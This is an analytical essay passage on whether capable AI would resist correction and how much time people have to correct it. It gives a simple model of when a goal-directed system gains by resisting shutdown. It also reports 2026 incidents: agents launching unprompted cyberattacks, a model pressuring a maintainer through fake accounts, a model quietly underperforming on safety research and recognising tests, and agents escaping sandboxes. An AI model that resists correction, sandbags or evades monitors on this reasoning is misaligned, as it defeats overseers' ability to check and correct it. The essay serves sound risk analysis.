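The usual argument that capable AI would resist correction relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to corner the market in tin both need money, information, and to stay alive. An AI system with the goal of keeping a warehouse stocked can't do that once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death or want power.

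A simple model shows when such a system would act on that reason. Suppose that, measured by its current goal, an outcome with no interference is worth 1. If it accepts correction, people give it a different goal, and the result is worth only v by the old standard. If it resists, it succeeds with probability s and gets 1. Otherwise people shut it down, and it gets 0. It does better by resisting if

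s > v

If v is 0.3, the system cooperates while its chance of winning is below 30% and resists once greater abilities raise that chance above 30%, even though its goal hasn't changed. Years of obedience from a system that could not have won are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could.

The argument can also fail in two ways under this model. Training might make the system value correction as much as finishing its task, so that v is 1 and it never gains by resisting. Or the system might have no stable goal to protect.

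People who make the argument have to show that capable AI would have stable goals and that those goals would be bad. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives three common reasons to expect goals before discussing possible gaps in the case. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will want them. Training may also produce them by accident. Finally, "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goals will become more consistent in pursuing them. For example, a trader who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could pay for a series of swaps and end up with his original drink. A system that learns from such losses might correct its inconsistencies.

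The commercial reason is partly convincing, since companies already sell AI agents that pursue goals. But an agent that works on a customer's accounts for an afternoon needn't have any goal that lasts until the next job. The coherence arguments have a similar gap. They give a system a reason to avoid contradicting itself, but a perfectly consistent system could still have no goals beyond its current task. Bensinger and colleagues make two separate claims, that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Resistance on the scale they fear requires both to be true.

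Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and suspects that nobody can define instrumental convergence well enough to make real predictions with it. Arepo also puts it in a reference class of sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and gives that class a very low success rate. As with Green's list of false alarms, the rate depends on which predictions are included. Arepo is more persuasive in asking how well the idea describes actual AI systems. The inequality above is clear enough, but it applies only to a system that has a v.

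### Pinker's objections

In his September letter, Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. In an earlier article, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he had argued that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. He also criticized the "fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power", which he thought came from confusing two traits that happen to occur together in humans.

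Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply a will to power, but the warehouse system doesn't need one. His point about stupidity is weaker. A fraudster knows that his victims want to keep their savings and takes the money anyway. An AI system could likewise understand what people want without acting on it. Pinker's claim that people wouldn't put such a system in charge is stronger. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports it, but developers can hold back a faulty model only if they notice the fault.

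*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter in the novelist's voice, picks out several arguments from Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Pinker describes intelligence as a mechanism, not an elixir, and dismisses numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". He also regards AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. According to Robbins, Alexander replies that people will hand that power over to the machines.

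An AI's dependence on people is an obstacle to a takeover. If it killed the workers at its power stations, it would soon stop running, so for now its chance of success, s, is very low. In AI 2027, the system covers the land with its own factories and solar panels before it kills people. The protection Pinker describes therefore lasts only as long as people don't let machines run the mines, chip plants and power stations without them. Companies would have a strong incentive to allow this if machines were cheaper, which is also how gradual disempowerment begins.

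Pinker argues that any intelligent system has to learn by observation and experiment. An AI system working against its supervisors would therefore have to learn what they check and how they respond, and its early attempts would probably be clumsy enough for people to catch. But Alexander points out that abilities tend to improve together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either. Developers might therefore struggle to build a system that is brilliant at research but bad at strategy.

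### What current models have done

In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

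In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI investigated why in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This fits poorly with Pinker's view that a dangerous system would have to be oblivious to people's other goals.

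Mythos 5 tried to use deception to get past a person who was in its way, which a copper deposit cannot do. But the incident isn't evidence that the model had lasting goals of its own, because it was working on a task that AISI had given it. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also set up the tasks wrongly, so the tasks had no apparent solution. AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

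Developers can correct some of this behavior. After another incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This looks like ordinary engineering, in which people find a fault and fix it.

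But Transformer reports that Astra often recognizes when someone is testing it, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made its own tests less useful. A model that recognized every test could score 0% whether or not developers had fixed the fault, a problem the breeder didn't have when testing against stem rust in the greenhouse. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were in a test.

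In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra also sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was presented as research on making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

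This bears directly on the hope of using AI to correct AI, because the work that suffered was research on how to correct AI. It is weaker evidence that Astra was acting to protect itself. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Astra may have picked up a general reluctance to do work that looked harmful, without any plan that lasted from one task to the next. Still, if a model quietly does safety research badly, the research is just as bad with or without such a plan.

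In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning goals or behavior that differ from what people intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

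METR had reason to think that s in the earlier inequality was low, but it had little assurance about v. Its review therefore means that the present lack of catastrophes is a poor guide to more capable models, since the risk is low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, which developers are trying to increase. The review isn't evidence that any current model would resist if it could.

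### How much weight the resource record keeps

Return to the person who started with a 20% estimate of AI catastrophe and gave the 20 failed resource forecasts half weight, which lowered her estimate to 10%. Suppose she did this because the forecasts persuaded her that people usually overcome such dangers. She might decide that half weight is still right if capable AI would accept correction, but that a weight of 0.05 is enough if it would resist. In the second case, her estimate is

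2 / (10 + 20 × 0.05) ≈ 18%

If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her overall estimate is about 14%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and she uses the same starting estimate for both cases, although she might reasonably start higher for an AI that resists. But they show that the disanalogy can remove most of the reassurance she got from the resource record, yet can't by itself raise her estimate above the 20% she started with unless she also has evidence that AI will resist correction and succeed.

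The disanalogy doesn't address Recht's complaint about the forecasters' method. It may make the problem worse, because forecasters can easily invent a clever plan for an imaginary opponent without anyone being able to readily check whether it would work.

For takeover claims, then, it makes sense to give the resource record much less weight as evidence of what protects us. How much less depends on how likely very capable AI is to have stable goals, and the incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on that but don't settle it. The record should keep its weight for AI accidents in which the system has no goal to defend, such as a faulty program shutting down a power grid, because engineers can look for that fault as they would for a crack in a bridge.

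Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to resist correction, so their ability to do so is no reason to discount the record of resource forecasts in that case, though the lack of a helpful price signal still is one. People might resist correction instead. A company that earns billions from replacing workers can hire lobbyists, fund candidates and threaten to move abroad, and like Yamani, it can watch its opponents and adjust.

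## How much time there is to notice and correct a mistake

A danger that never adapts can still cause harm if people respond too late. *The Limits to Growth* illustrates this with a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a whole pond in 30 days, choking everything else in it. On the 25th day it covers only about 3% of the pond. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half, which happens on the 29th day and leaves him one day to act. If he needs two days to find a boat and shears, he will lose the pond.

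Meadows and colleagues called this kind of failure *overshoot*, growth past a safe limit because the correction comes late. It requires fast growth, a limit and a delayed response. One of their real examples was the pesticide DDT. In their simulation, the world started using less DDT in 1970, but the amount in fish kept rising for about another decade because DDT takes years to travel from the fields to the sea.

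AI-risk claims have the same structure. Capability grows, and the limit is the point beyond which people can no longer reliably correct the systems. The delay is the time people need to notice a dangerous fault, agree on a response and make it work. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* also compares Meadows and colleagues with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both feared a threat of unprecedented scale that could arrive with little notice. One reader replied that people who worry about either disaster tend to be deeply suspicious of those who worry about the other.

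### Growth during the delay

If something doubles every T years and a correction takes D years, then in the meantime it grows by a factor of

2^(D / T)

Resource use that grows continuously at 4% a year doubles in about 17 years, so it grows by a factor of 2.2 during a 20-year delay. An AI capability that doubles every six months would grow 16-fold during a two-year delay, and one that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold. To limit growth to a factor of 2.2, people would have to respond within about seven months if the capability doubles every six months, or about five months if it doubles every four.

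METR's time horizon has recently been doubling in less than seven months, so these rates are realistic. They may already be too low for the leading companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself causes about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR found that progress there has about doubled in speed but didn't give a doubling time. If the doubling time had fallen from four months to two, a two-year delay would allow growth by a factor of 4,096.

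We can infer little about harm from these measurements, because danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length. A model that can finish tasks 4,096 times as long might be no more dangerous, or one small improvement might take it past the point where people could stop it. If such a point exists, how far below it the systems are when people notice the problem matters more than how much they have grown. Suppose people notice at one-eighth of the dangerous level. Three doublings remain, which would take about 50 years for the resource and 18 months for an AI capability that doubles every six months. Noticing at one-sixteenth would add only one more doubling. Nobody knows what the fraction is for AI.

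The people who prevented famine had more time. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, while its population grew by about 11%. A capability that doubles every six months grows by 11% in four weeks. The larger harvest also took more than five years to achieve, since Borlaug had started breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944. A critic who cites this harvest as a reason for calm about AI has to argue that people could correct AI within weeks, or that they have already done most of the work needed to correct it.

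But AI mistakes may also be much quicker to correct. DDT stays in the sea after farmers stop spraying, and a young population keeps growing for decades after couples start having fewer children. A program on a company's own computers stops as soon as someone shuts it down. The growth depends only on D / T, so responding twice as fast helps exactly as much as halving the growth rate.

### Speed, visibility and second chances

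How fast a danger develops doesn't determine how easy it is to notice or whether people can recover from it, but people often argue about whether there is time to deal with AI as if a fast danger must also be hidden and final. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly, but the damage was hard to see. The hole over Antarctica surprised scientists in 1985, eleven years after the first warning, and software at NASA had flagged a satellite's low readings as probable errors. A blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada within minutes, but it was obvious, and most of them had power again within two days. An asteroid on course for Earth might be visible for years, and people might still be unable to recover if it hit.

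In most takeover claims, the danger would be fast, hidden and final, and each part needs its own evidence. METR's curves are relevant only to speed. Models have recognized some tests as tests, which is evidence that a fault could stay hidden but doesn't show that it would be fatal.

Gradual disempowerment would be slower, but the delay in correcting it might get longer as the problem grew. In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) describe a similar pattern in the AI industry's use of electricity, water and data. In the simplest model, growth slows as it approaches a limit and then levels off, but in "overshoot and collapse" it also damages whatever was supporting it. They fear that the industry's ways around its limits only postpone the trouble and leave other people with the damage. In gradual disempowerment, growth damages people's ability to respond. Workers whom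 AI has replaced can't strike for a change in policy, so a correction that would have taken them two years might take ten, or never come.

### The first critical attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure. Early airliners crashed, investigators found out why, and later airliners were safer. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can learn to control superhuman AI this way. They say the first system able to overpower humanity must already be under control, because otherwise nobody will be left to build a better one.

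In this argument, an attempt is *critical* if failure would kill everyone. Developers can first make thousands of attempts with weaker systems, but a weaker system may behave well only because it couldn't win against humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The engineers could easily have fixed the mistake if they had found it in time, and they could still build other probes after losing this one.

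Suppose an AI design has 20 serious faults, of which 18 show up in weaker systems and two appear only in a system strong enough to win. Developers can find and fix all 18 by testing the weaker systems, but those tests will never reveal the other two. The argument depends on at least one fault appearing only in a system that strong.

In the earlier example, the warehouse system resists correction once its chance of success passes 30%. If its abilities improve gradually, it first tries when that chance is just above 30%, so there is about a 70% chance that it fails and people find out. But if a new version raises its chance of success from 20% to 90% in one step, its first attempt will probably succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore much stronger if AI improves in large jumps. Small steps give some protection, provided that people recognize a failed attempt as resistance to correction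 and act on it before the next version.

One success wouldn't be enough, since every later and more capable system would be another critical attempt. If ten attempts each had an independent 95% chance of going well, there would be about a 60% chance that all of them did. The odds would be better if the first safe system helped to control later ones.

### Slow deployment and repeated repairs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have much more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a capability, building products with it and getting organizations to adopt them. They think adoption will take decades, because organizations have to change the way they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rearranged them around electric motors, almost 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Adoption is slower still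 where mistakes are dangerous. Companies will trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so people should find most faults while they are still easy to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the delay formula to the power that people hand over to AI, which may grow much more slowly than AI's abilities. If the number of important decisions that AI makes doubles every five years, it grows by only 32% during a two-year delay. That growth rate is closer to those in the resource forecasts than to METR's curve.

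Adoption hasn't been slow everywhere, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in only four years AI went from struggling to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the code that leading AI companies use. He describes political institutions as far slower. AI companies are unusually eager to use their own products, so their adoption of AI is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt it. But a takeover would probably start at an AI company, and a model could do harm before it has any customers if it can act while its developers are still testing it.

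### Stopping an AI that got out

OpenAI's models acted outside the company during testing in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of its agents got out of a *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered on July 20 and shut down. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it noticed this only because of the attack. In June, another agent had got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website. The Australian authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

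OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. Staff would then pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

On September 20, with the new system in place, a model working on a research question without internet access found a gap in the network filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off within minutes and that someone soon acknowledged it. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff ended it by hand. Under the August procedure, it should have stopped within half an hour of the alert.

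OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company now has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes, though it doesn't claim they are unbreakable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system breaks down.

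The 35 seconds begin only after someone, or an automatic rule, has decided to stop the model. The whole delay is

D = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

In September, OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes but took hours to stop the run, so the new system speeds up the slowest step. In the message board case, noticing took months. If it took three months, cutting the time to stop from two and a half hours to 35 seconds would have shortened the whole delay by about 0.1%. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy running on someone else's.

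Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite September in support of their view, as an example of repeated correction working as it should. The July attack led OpenAI to improve its monitoring, the monitors caught the next known escape within minutes, and that escape did little damage. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again when new problems appear. But a model found a gap in the improved sandboxes after only about five weeks, and it wasn't trying to take control of anything. Monitoring may also have missed other cases. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, and that OpenAI hadn't replied to questions about it.

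So OpenAI could stop a problem quickly once it knew what to look for, but we can't infer much from that about how long a new kind of problem would go unnoticed, especially if a model were hiding it. The July attack was so conspicuous that it also exposed the message board, a clue that a more careful model might not have given OpenAI.

### Slowing down by six weeks

The other way to gain time is to slow the growth. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed and depends on how people build it. He thinks they should slow down enough to build it safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained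 system) from theft and improve the model's alignment. The delay was a precaution and had not been prompted by any incident.

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. At a doubling time of four months, a capability grows by about 2% in three days.

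Lifland's figure measures how much later the danger arrives, not how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to fix a serious fault, the delay could be worth far more than three days. The figure also depends on the forecasters' model of how AI would become able to replace the best human AI researchers, which they expect in 2027.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait again, but it is limited because researchers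 carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would require an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants to stop. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After learning about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

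A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 shortens it by 69%, while slowing from 90 to 85 shortens it by only 11%. Either reduction may be enough if the driver sees the cliff edge just in time. If fog hides the edge completely, slowing down only delays the fall, unless the fog lifts or a passenger finds a map first. Amodei is betting that safety research will help people see the edge in time, but Häggström doesn't want to rely on that.

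### Losses nobody can undo

Resource collapse, like AI, may leave no second chance. In the early nineteenth century, North America had billions of passenger pigeons. Hunters shot and netted them in enormous numbers and sent them to the cities by train. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio legislature considered a bill to protect the bird and concluded that it "needs no protection". The last one died in the Cincinnati zoo in 1914. People could watch the decline for decades, but once the pigeon was extinct, no law could bring it back.

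The resource record therefore looks more reassuring if we count only crops, which farmers can replant, and leave out species. Extinctions also weaken the claim that irreversible loss sets AI apart. But people survived the passenger pigeon's extinction and could apply what they learned. The loss helped win support for the Lacey Act of 1900, an early American law against trade in illegally killed wildlife, which benefited other birds. After an AI takeover that killed everyone, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the pigeon's case, because people would live to see what had gone wrong, even if they could no longer reverse it.
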